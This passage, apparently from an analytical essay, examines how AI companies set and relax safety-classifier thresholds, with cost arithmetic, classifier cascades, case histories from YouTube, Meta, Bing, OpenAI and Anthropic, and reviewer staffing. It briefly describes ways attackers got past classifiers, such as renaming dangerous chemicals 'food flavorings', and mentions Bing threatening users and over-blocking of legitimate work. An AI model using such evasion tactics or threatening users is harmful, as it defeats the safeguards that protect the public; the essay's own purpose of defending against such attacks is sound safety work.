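Elkan points out that costs need not be monetary. If the safeguard refuses to answer, a false flag may deny a nursing student an explanation of drug overdoses. If it calls the police, a false flag may bring armed officers to an innocent person's door. The same classifier therefore needs a different threshold for each action, low for displaying a helpline number and much higher for a police referral.

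The harm counted for a miss should include only what a flag would have prevented, which is why Ling and Sheng subtract any harm that remains after a correct detection. If reviewers and police can stop only half of the attacks the classifier flags, each catch is worth half as much. An attack would then have to be 800 times as bad as a false flag, rather than 400, to justify the tighter threshold.

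#### Scores and probabilities

The rule also requires *p* to be a calibrated probability, meaning that about 1% of the conversations rated at 1% are dangerous. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated. Because dangerous examples are rare, engineers commonly train a classifier on a more balanced mixture. If half of the training examples were dangerous, an output of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 in that mixture. In live traffic, where one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 1,000. Elkan proved the general formula for this conversion, which assumes that dangerous and harmless conversations each look the same in training as in use.

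If that assumption is doubtful, engineers can still choose a threshold without exact probabilities. Ling and Sheng note that the classifier only has to rank cases in the right order, because engineers can then test a series of thresholds on labelled examples and pick the one whose errors do the least total harm. This method requires enough labelled examples of real danger, which few companies have for mass violence.

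### What a single miss can justify

A classifier with 80% sensitivity misses one dangerous conversation in five. In the example, this happens 20 times a day, though most of the people involved never carry out an attack. A miss that ends in a death is terrible, but it is weak evidence that the classifier has got worse. If engineers measured the 80% on a test set of 100 dangerous conversations, adding the new case gives 80 out of 101, or 79.2%. This drop of less than one percentage point is negligible, because the original estimate had a margin of error from about 71% to 87%. Adding the case also biases the estimate slightly downward, because the company learned of this conversation only after it ended badly, and nobody added the ones the classifier caught that week.

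Tightening may still be right if the miss shows that the company was wrong about something else.

The classifier may have a gap that the tests could not reveal. If all 100 test conversations were in English and the missed conversation was in Tagalog, the 80% figure does not measure the classifier's sensitivity in Tagalog. That sensitivity could be close to zero, so even one miss is important evidence. The company can tighten the threshold for Tagalog while engineers collect examples and retrain, if the replay shows that tightening would catch such cases.

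Copycats can raise the base rate. After the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Vidgen proposed in *Four ways social media platforms could stop the spread of hateful content* that platforms adjust the sensitivity of their hate-detection tools after attacks, because terrorism causes huge spikes in online hate. Ling and Sheng show that doubling the base rate has the same effect on the best decision as doubling the weight given to a miss. With 200 dangerous conversations a day in the example, the tighter threshold catches 20 more of them and adds 200 false flags for each one. The real number of false flags would be somewhat higher, since millions of harmless people also talk about an attack in the days after it. Copycat risk fades, so the tighter setting needs an end date, as do the emergency changes that Meta, YouTube and OpenAI have made.

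The company may also have given the harm too little weight. Perhaps it treated a miss as 100 times as bad as a false flag, and after meeting the victims' families its managers think 1,000 would be closer. They are entitled to change their minds, but this reason for tightening the threshold is the easiest to confuse with fear of bad publicity. One test is whether they will apply the new ratio to every safeguard against the same kind of harm, including those journalists haven't asked about.

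### Narrower and softer changes

Tightening the threshold globally affects all 10 million conversations, including those in which the risk has not changed. O'Brien and colleagues recommend restrictions that a developer can scale and target. Suppose that after an attack one country has 5% of the traffic but 30 of the 100 dangerous conversations. Tightening only there would catch three more dangerous conversations a day and add about 200 false flags, or about 67 per extra catch, compared with 400 for a global change. Some users will hide their location, and copycats may live elsewhere, so targeting by country works best when the danger is local.

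Applying a tighter threshold only to conversations about violence would leave most of the 4,000 extra false flags in place, because a violence classifier's false flags already fall mostly on crime novelists, history students and people discussing the news. Finer distinctions within a topic work better. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Its classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, are meant to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. Until the company has better ways to confirm who is asking, they are also meant to block high-risk work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). They let through many lower-risk requests, such as scans of publicly accessible systems, but still block a large fraction of these. They should allow ordinary debugging.

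Thresholds can also differ between groups of users. A stricter threshold is fairly easy to defend for accounts that are new or have earlier violations. A stricter threshold for people of a certain nationality or with a certain medical diagnosis would burden a great many innocent people, and dangerous members could avoid it by lying about belonging to the group. Companies can also relax safeguards for people whose work they have verified, as Anthropic does for some biologists.

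#### Acting more gently on a flag

Another way to limit the damage is to respond more mildly when the classifier fires. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those that show signs of acute distress, to a model better suited to them. If a user minds this only a tenth as much as a refusal, 4,000 false flags do as much damage as 400 refusals would. But switching to a safer model prevents only harm that depends on the model's answers. The safer model may withhold a recipe for a poison, but it doesn't reduce the danger from somebody who already owns a gun and has decided to use it.

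Companies can delay penalties until they have more evidence. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers, explains that an organization whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organization loses access to the model. Vidgen suggested that platforms quarantine suspect posts after an attack and review them later, so that innocent users' posts aren't permanently deleted.

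According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards by billing users for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. As of September 2026, it did so only for biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs) and the development of advanced language models, the categories in which its false-positive rates were lowest. Even a small charge penalizes the user when the flag is false, so it is sensible to match penalties to precision. This is also a reason not to ban people automatically at a threshold where 98% of flags are false.

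Sometimes the company can leave the threshold alone and improve how the model responds. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that retraining, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. In later work, OpenAI gave the model short safety summaries of earlier chats so it could recognise a risk that builds up over time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries, so this safeguard seems to affect harmless users very little. The lower accuracy score still matters, because a wrong note about a user's state of mind could affect later conversations.

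### Adding a second classifier

A company can often tighten a threshold without annoying more users if a second, more accurate classifier checks the flags. In the example, suppose the second classifier reads all 5,090 conversations that the tighter threshold flags each day. It clears 4,000 of the 5,000 harmless ones and wrongly clears 3 of the 90 dangerous ones. The company then catches 87 dangerous conversations, seven more than at the old threshold, with the same 1,000 false flags. Engineers call this a cascade. The second classifier needs more compute per conversation, but the total stays manageable because it reads only a small part of the traffic.

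The best public measurements come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Engineers train them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. The original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer, and attackers exploited the separation. For example, they could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless by itself.

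Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that reads both sides of the exchange, and then put cheaper classifiers in front of it. In the final version the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity that costs almost nothing. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two scores together decide whether to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

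| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. Here, a jailbreak counted as serious only if it extracted detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

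Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. That comparison is rather generous. The 0.38% corresponds to only 19 of the 5,000 conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% when they ran a system of the older design themselves. Against that figure, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses more queries than the simpler cascade, so Anthropic accepted some extra false flags in exchange for much less computation and perhaps better protection. The evidence for better protection is weak. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the 1.7 expected at the simpler cascade's rate, and that difference could easily be chance.

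The reduction in refusals from escalating flagged queries instead of refusing them is much clearer. Refusing everything the probe flagged would turn away 550,000 of every 10 million queries. The full system refuses about 5,000, the same number as the tighter threshold in the invented example. None of these figures measures the system's sensitivity to the dangerous people who actually use the product, because the testers were deliberately attacking it, for example by disguising questions as computer code, which a troubled teenager doesn't do.

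### The wide margin around Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately accepted many more false flags. Its classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier detected one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many queries and these classifiers cover far more subjects.

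Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it knowingly blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that at launch the margin included almost all biology questions, because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This applies the cost rule with an enormous C_FN and a C_FP that the fallback model keeps fairly low.

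It was still high for some users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. A scientist could therefore lose about two in five correct answers while the average across all users looked modest. Before tightening a threshold, a company should look at the false flags for each group of users as well as the total.

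Three days after the launch, the US government restricted the model because Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Although the repair was narrow, it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. By Anthropic's account, then, the classifier prevented little harm that an attacker could not cause with another model. The classifier did address the government's concern, and the restrictions ended on June 30.

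In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe in detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, switches to the weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%, although questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them. A better classifier can reduce false flags without letting more harmful requests through, which is not possible by loosening the threshold on the same classifier. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no sensitivity figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new version misses more of that research than the old one did.

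Anthropic relaxed its safeguards further in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of one company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its customers had been trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A developer can easily overlook customers who leave because of false flags, since they no longer appear in its refusal statistics.

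## What past emergency tightening did and how it was ended

Online platforms and AI companies have tightened their safeguards in several emergencies, but they have published little about how they relaxed them afterwards. YouTube tightened its safeguards in 2019 because of a surge of violent videos and in 2020 because it had too few reviewers, and Meta did so in 2023 during another surge. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic acted after problems with their own models or safeguards, which is closer to the situation of a company responding to a severe-harm miss. A single miss usually doesn't mean that the base rate of harmful content has risen, as it does in a surge, so a company that tightens after one miss should expect more false flags per catch than a platform making the same change during a surge.

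### YouTube without human review

#### The Christchurch videos, 2019

The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 streamed the killings live on Facebook, and other people uploaded copies to YouTube, at times one every second. Engineers immediately made a digital fingerprint of the original video so that software could delete copies. Uploaders got around this by adding watermarks, resizing the clips or turning the people in them into animations.

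The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*, a reprinted Washington Post report, describes how Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, let software remove flagged videos without waiting for a moderator. Normally, a moderator decides whether to remove a video that the software flags. Such a change makes a safeguard stricter even if nobody changes a score, because a flag alone is then enough for removal. Still dissatisfied the next day, Mohan also disabled the tool for searching recent uploads.

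YouTube took down tens of thousands of versions, and after about 24 hours its managers felt they were getting the problem under control. They published no count of the harmless videos the software deleted. In a public radio interview, KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings*, Mohan said the company knew it would catch legitimate news organizations, which could appeal and get their videos back. Appeals are a weak remedy for news, because a report restored two days later has lost much of its audience.

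YouTube said it planned to keep both measures until the crisis subsided. The company was already estimating how fast copies arrived, so it could have promised to bring the moderators back at a more exact point, for example once the rate had stayed below one copy an hour for a day.

#### The pandemic, 2020

In the spring of 2020 YouTube sent reviewers home because of Covid-19. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos online, or it could let software remove videos that nobody had checked. It chose the second option and deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Some of the counts below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*,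 and the shares of removals are calculated from those counts.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals upheld | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
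| Videos reinstated as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

To protect uploaders, YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals and limited strikes, the penalties that can eventually cost people their channel. If software removed a video without human review, YouTube issued a strike only when it was very confident in the decision. The benefit to viewers is harder to judge. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 42% of the removed videos had no views. The software may have caught them quickly, or many of them may never have found an audience anyway.

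The measure was tied to a staff shortage, so it could end when the shortage ended. As reviewers returned, YouTube sent them first to the areas where they would make the most difference.

#### Why appeals don't give the error rate

Half of the appeals succeeded, but the error rate across all 11.4 million removals was probably lower. People are more likely to appeal when they believe they have broken no rule, and spammers may upload more videos instead of appealing. Spam accounted for 3.2 million of the removals.

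The 1.4% of removals that YouTube reversed almost certainly understates the share that were mistaken. Many people whose harmless videos are removed never notice, or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble. Withholding strikes also gives uploaders less reason to appeal, because all they have lost is one video. Between the two quarters, the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, but the share of removals that people appealed hardly changed, so a company that watched only the appeal rate would have seen nothing unusual.

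YouTube's figures are compatible with very different error rates. They fit a 10% error rate if about 14% of uploaders whose videos were wrongly removed appealed, along with 1.6% of the others. They also fit a 30% error rate if those appeal rates were about 4.7% and 2%. Only a random sample of all removed videos, appealed or not, can settle the question. If people had checked 1,000 such videos and found 100 harmless ones, YouTube could have put its error rate at between 8% and 12%.

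### Meta after October 7, 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Meta's Instagram. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* that managers made the automatic filters stricter. When hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, managers tightened the filters again, but only there.

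According to the Journal, Meta normally hid a comment when its software gave at least 80% certainty that the comment broke the rules. Meta halved this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and soon afterwards lowered it to 25% for the Palestinian territories. A letter to Meta from Senator Warren's office and Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* both take these figures from the Journal, so the two accounts aren't independent.

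If the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 80% implies that wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as leaving up one that breaks the rules. A threshold of 25% implies that leaving up the violation is three times as bad as wrongly hiding a comment. A company may reasonably change its priorities that much in a war. But Schechner and colleagues also reported that Meta's tools performed poorly on the Palestinian dialect of Arabic, so a comment scored at 25% may not have had a 25% chance of breaking the rules.

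Meta explained that it used a separate threshold because more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it needed a lower setting to get the results it had achieved elsewhere. This approach aims for a similar level of visible abuse in each region but treats individual commenters differently. A comment that scored 30% would disappear if its author lived in Ramallah but stay up if the author lived in Tel Aviv. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* (2024) describes internal messages in which an engineer warned that the change could introduce a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta confirmed to the BBC that it had moderated these comments more strictly, and defended the step as a response to a spike in hateful content.

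#### What is known about the effect

Meta has not said how many comments it wrongly hid. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship, from more than 60 countries, and acknowledged that they were not necessarily representative. In over 300 of them, the user could not appeal because the appeal mechanism malfunctioned, so those errors would not appear in statistics like YouTube's.

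The BBC compared engagement with news organizations' Facebook pages in the year before the attack and the year after it. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian organizations, but rose by nearly 37% for 20 Israeli ones and by almost 100% for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. Meta said that pages posting only about the war were more likely to see an effect on engagement. The comparison makes it likely that something reduced the reach of Palestinian outlets, but it doesn't show that the reported thresholds did, since those were for comments on Instagram.

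#### The Oversight Board's two decisions

The best account of Meta's measures comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta told the Board that it had lowered its classifiers' thresholds for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying in material from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. The Board's account gives no percentages and describes the removal of posts, so it can't be used to check the figures for hidden comments.

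The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, near a hospital in Gaza. Software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, because classifiers had scored the video as very likely to break the rules. An appeal that goes back to the same kind of classifier can't correct the classifier's mistakes. The Board suggested that the lowered removal threshold may have made matters worse, but a score high enough for the appeal to be rejected might well have exceeded the normal threshold too. If so, human review would have helped the user more than restoring the normal threshold.

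The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional measures if they are temporary and proportionate. It gave Meta some credit for withholding strikes when software removed a copy of a video that staff had already judged to violate the rules. This protected people's accounts, but the public still lost access to the footage. The Board thought a warning screen would have been enough. Meta conceded that it should not have removed the video, and it restored the video behind a warning screen. It also told the Board that such decisions involve "competing values and trade-offs".

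The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision describes a rule that Meta loosened in stages. At first the company removed all footage of visible victims at the moment of attack, even when people shared it to condemn the attack. Families of hostages then began to post such videos to draw attention to their relatives. Around October 20 Meta allowed them behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review, because it doubted it had enough reviewers for everyone. It extended the exception to all accounts on November 16 and announced it on December 5.

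The Board agreed with the original ban and the exception, but found that Meta should have moved faster. It also objected to the order of the stages, because Meta had used the list, which exists to prevent mistakes, to give some people more permissive rules for nearly four weeks.

Meta had described its lowered thresholds as temporary, but by December 11, more than nine weeks after the attack, it had not restored the original ones. A year later it told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

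### Limits on Bing and ChatGPT

In February 2023, days after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, long conversations led it to threaten users and, in one case, to declare its love for a journalist. Microsoft capped conversations at five turns and each user at 50 turns a day. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60, and it kept raising them over the following months. Numerical limits, such as turn caps and classifier thresholds, are easy to loosen in steps because engineers can check the effects of each change before making the next.

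OpenAI's restrictions of 2025 were much less precise. After acknowledging failures in how ChatGPT handled people in crisis, the company made the chatbot what its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called "pretty restrictive". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* reports that he announced in an October post that OpenAI would relax most of these restrictions. He conceded that they had made ChatGPT less useful and less enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. This was the main objection to the tightening, and OpenAI did not quantify it.

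Critics objected that OpenAI might be loosening its restrictions too soon. Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, but he cited no results to support this. OpenAI didn't publish figures from its mental health tests until later that month. Meanwhile, politicians were considering tighter rules, and Senator Josh Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors.

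Altman also announced that emergency restrictions would be lifted, returning to the earlier rules. In the same announcement, he said the company planned to go beyond those rules around December by allowing erotica for verified adults. Evidence that the emergency has passed supports the first change, but the second needs separate justification. When a company combines the two, it is hard for outsiders to tell which risk it has tested.

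### Anthropic's corrections in 2026

Anthropic loosened several safeguards on Claude Fable 5 within three months of its launch in June 2026. Only one of them, a new, stricter cybersecurity classifier, was a response to a reported failure. Anthropic promised to reduce this classifier's false positives but set no date or target. It also suspended the model for everyone from June 12 until July 1, because US government restrictions barred foreign nationals from using it and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

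By September, Anthropic had reported that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 at launch. Fable 5 launched before the stricter classifier was added, so this suggests that the company more than undid the extra blocking, although the comparison is between two different models. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, and its safeguards still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

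The biology safeguards were a precaution, not a response to a failure. Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in August, which mainly helped people with everyday health and classroom questions. The company is developing separate access for professional researchers. This is a good way to leave an emergency setting because it eases restrictions on harmless users before the company has solved the hardest cases.

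The third correction made a hidden safeguard visible. At launch, Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, and it did not tell users when the restriction applied. According to the company's explanation, recorded by the programmer Simon Willison, a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses. The company said a hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It made the blocks visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

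A visible block is better than a hidden restriction for someone whose harmless request triggers the safeguard, even if visible blocks happen more often, because the person can rephrase the question, use another model or complain. The company can also use complaints to find where its classifier is wrong, and it won't get them from users who can't see that they were restricted.

### Why temporary measures tend to stay

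People inside Meta objected to the lower Palestinian threshold within two weeks of the attack, but the company still had not restored its thresholds seven weeks after the Journal reported their objections. Meta's doubts about reviewer capacity, which slowed the hostage exception, may have contributed. Incentives probably matter too. If a manager restores the old threshold and an attack follows, everyone will know who made the decision, whereas leaving the lower one in place means that thousands of people each lose a post or an answer, and most never find out why.

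A period without incidents might mean that the danger has passed or that the emergency restrictions are working, so it doesn't show whether they can be lifted. A cautious manager will assume the restrictions are working.

The number of dangerous conversations caught can also mislead a manager who is deciding when to end the tightening. The invented company from the discussion of thresholds normally has 100 dangerous conversations a day and catches 80 of them at a threshold of 900. After an attack, copycats double the dangerous conversations to 200, and the company tightens the threshold to 850 and catches 180 a day. Once the copycats have gone, it catches 90 a day, because the tighter threshold catches more of the ordinary cases. A manager who waits for the count to return to 80 before loosening the threshold will never loosen it, and may believe the whole time that the danger is still above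 normal.

### A procedure for ending a measure

The company should plan the end of a measure when it introduces it. Engineers record the old and new thresholds, the reason for the change, its owner and its expiry date. At expiry, the owner has to produce evidence to extend the measure, which would otherwise continue by default. For a surge, 14 days is a reasonable first period. If a miss could kill many people and the underlying fault is still there, expiry should trigger a decision by senior managers, not an automatic return to the old setting.

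The measure's owner should be someone accountable for false flags as well as misses. An owner judged only on misses will probably extend the measure every time it comes up for review. The incident commander should not be the owner, because they will move on to the next incident.

#### Choosing the exit test

The test for ending the measure should match the reason for imposing it, and the company should set the test's numerical thresholds in advance.

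| Reason for tightening | Possible exit test | Past cases |
|---|---|---|
| A surge of harmful material | Confirmed cases above the old threshold stay near their earlier level for a week | YouTube in 2019, Meta in 2023 |
| Too few reviewers | Reviewers can again check a normal day's flags within a day | YouTube in 2020 |
| A gap in the classifier or model | A repaired version catches the missed case and variants of it, and catches as much as before elsewhere | Bing in 2023, ChatGPT in 2025, Fable 5 in 2026 |

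The invented company can avoid the trap by counting only the dangerous conversations that score above 900, whatever threshold is in force. There are about 1,120 of these a week at the height of the surge and about 560 in an ordinary week. The company could decide to end the measure after a week with fewer than 630, a number that an ordinary week would rarely exceed by chance.

This test could fail if copycats learn to phrase messages to score just under 900. Reviewers should therefore also read conversations that score between 850 and 900, but a sample of 1,000 of these extra flags would be too small to reveal much about the danger. Reviewers would expect to find five dangerous conversations in a sample that size during the surge and two or three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

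#### Checking blocked cases and loosening in stages

A sample of that size is much better for studying false flags. Each week, people should read a random selection of blocked cases, including those nobody appealed, and note the language and subject of each harmless one. If most of the harmless cases are in one dialect, the company can loosen the setting for that dialect first, or retrain the classifier on it. The readers shouldn't see the classifier's score, since a high number might sway them.

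When the exit test is met, the owner can loosen the threshold in steps. At the invented company, moving from 850 to 880 removes 3,000 of the 5,000 daily false flags and loses only three catches a day in ordinary traffic, so the company should take that step early, perhaps before the surge has fully ended. It can wait a week before returning to 900 and keep scoring conversations in the background so reviewers can sample what the looser setting lets through. If reviewers find that 880 is worth keeping, the company can make it permanent, but it should announce that decision instead of extending the emergency.

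As a last step, staff should restore the harmless posts and accounts that the measure removed, cancel the strikes it caused, and tell users that the rule has changed. Meta's hostage exception of November 16 covered only videos posted after that date. A hostage's relative whose video Meta had removed in October would have had to post it again, and Meta didn't announce the change for another 19 days.

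## Adding reviewers to handle the extra flags

The invented company's classifier flagged 1,080 conversations a day at the old threshold and flags 5,090 at the tighter one. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each flag and reads for six hours a day clears 60. Twenty reviewers clear 1,200, which was enough before the change. Now they fall behind by 3,890 a day, and after a week 27,230 conversations are waiting, about 480 of them dangerous. A new flag at the back of that queue will wait more than three weeks.

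The table shows what happens if the company changes the size of the team at that point.

| Reviewers on duty each day | Flags cleared per day | Daily change in the backlog | Time to clear 27,230 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,200 | +3,890 | Never |
| 85 | 5,100 | −10 | About 7½ years |
| 100 | 6,000 | −910 | About 30 days |
| 150 | 9,000 | −3,910 | About 7 days |

If everyone works five days out of seven, the company must employ 140 people to have 100 on duty every day. If those 100 reviewers start after four weeks instead of one, they need four months to catch up.

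### Why a queue needs spare capacity

Eighty-five reviewers can keep up only on average, because flags arrive unevenly and idle time in a quiet hour can't be saved for a later rush. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is *u* / (1 − *u*) times the time per case, where *u* is utilisation, the share of working time spent on cases. With six-minute cases, the wait is 24 minutes at 80% utilisation, 54 minutes at 90% and almost ten hours at 99%. Waits are much shorter when a large team shares one queue, but they also rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100%.

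Facebook built a simulator of its review queues to test staffing changes before making them. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in which managers consider giving reviewers in Texas an additional queue. The workload rises by 3%, taking utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%, but the average time from flag to decision rises from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) argues against a fixed threshold for sending posts to human review, because waits depend so much on the load. Its rule sends a post to reviewers only if the expected benefit of a human decision outweighs the delay it causes for other posts. The rule did better than fixed thresholds in simulations, though the paper assumes that human reviewers always judge correctly. A company could use the rule for spam, but it would be hard to defend closing a flagged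 threat of violence without human review because reviewers were busy.

### Who waits when the queue is sorted

If the twenty reviewers read the oldest flags first, they reach about 21 dangerous conversations a day, down from 80 before the company tightened the threshold. Without more reviewers, the stricter threshold has made the company slower to find the people in those conversations.

Sorting by score fixes most of this problem. Each day, reviewers first read the 1,080 conversations that score above 900, including 80 dangerous ones, and have time for another 120. But 4,010 conversations score between 850 and 900, and only ten of them are dangerous, so reviewers will find a dangerous one in this group about every three days. If the missed case that prompted the change scored 870, a similar conversation would now be flagged but probably go unread. Sorting therefore preserves the old level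 of protection, but the company needs more review capacity to benefit from the tighter threshold.

Makhijani and colleagues describe two ways to keep low-priority cases from waiting forever. The first adds points for time spent in the queue, so that an old flag eventually overtakes a newer one with a higher score. Adding more points per day means fewer cases miss their deadline, but urgent cases wait longer. The second reserves a share of reviewers' time, such as 40%, for the lower-priority queues. In their simulation, strict ranking prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, and reserved shares did better when there were more reviewers.

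Sorting can work extremely well when the signs of danger are plain. A national telehealth provider in the United States used keywords and a simple classifier to move possible crisis messages to the front of the queue. According to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health*, the median time before a crisis specialist assessed a message fell from nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. But only about a third of the flagged messages were false alarms, compared with 98% at the invented company.

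### People miss more of what they rarely see

Extra reviewers help only if they recognise the dangerous conversations. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, and they call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched images in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

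The effect also appears among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, keeping the share of all cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Prevalence was not the only difference, because they knew the second session was an experiment, but people probably try harder when they believe the patients are real.

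Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. A company that sets its classifier to flag more content may therefore inadvertently make its reviewers less likely to report a real violation, if violations become rarer among the items they review. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

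In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. This is a reason to keep review shifts short.

#### When more flags lead to fewer catches

Suppose the company's reviewers recognised 90% of the dangerous conversations flagged at the old threshold, catching 72 of 80 a day, when 7.4% of flags were dangerous. The tighter threshold flags 90 dangerous conversations a day, but only 1.8% of flags are dangerous. If the reviewers' hit rate stays at 90%, they catch 81 a day. If it falls to 75%, they catch 67.5, fewer than before, even with enough staff to read every flag. They need a hit rate of 80% (72 / 90) to catch as many as they did at the old threshold.

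The fall to 75% is an assumption. The real fall may well be smaller, because most experiments compare rare targets with targets that appear half the time, whereas dangerous conversations were already rare among the flags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game about airport security in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Dangerous conversations, at 1.8% of flags, might therefore be common enough for reviewers to keep spotting most of them. But if one dangerous conversation in twenty concerns poisoning, poisoning cases make up only about 0.09% of flags, and reviewers may hardly ever think of poisoning.

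Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every trial whether they were right. Most content reviewers rarely learn that, so the effect may be smaller for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen their idea of the target as it becomes rarer. A reviewer who reads only crime fiction for a week might start to see it as threatening. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses, perhaps because its task was easy. These studies used images rather than conversations, so the company should measure its reviewers' hit rate before and after the change.

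### How to run a reviewer surge

#### Finding the people

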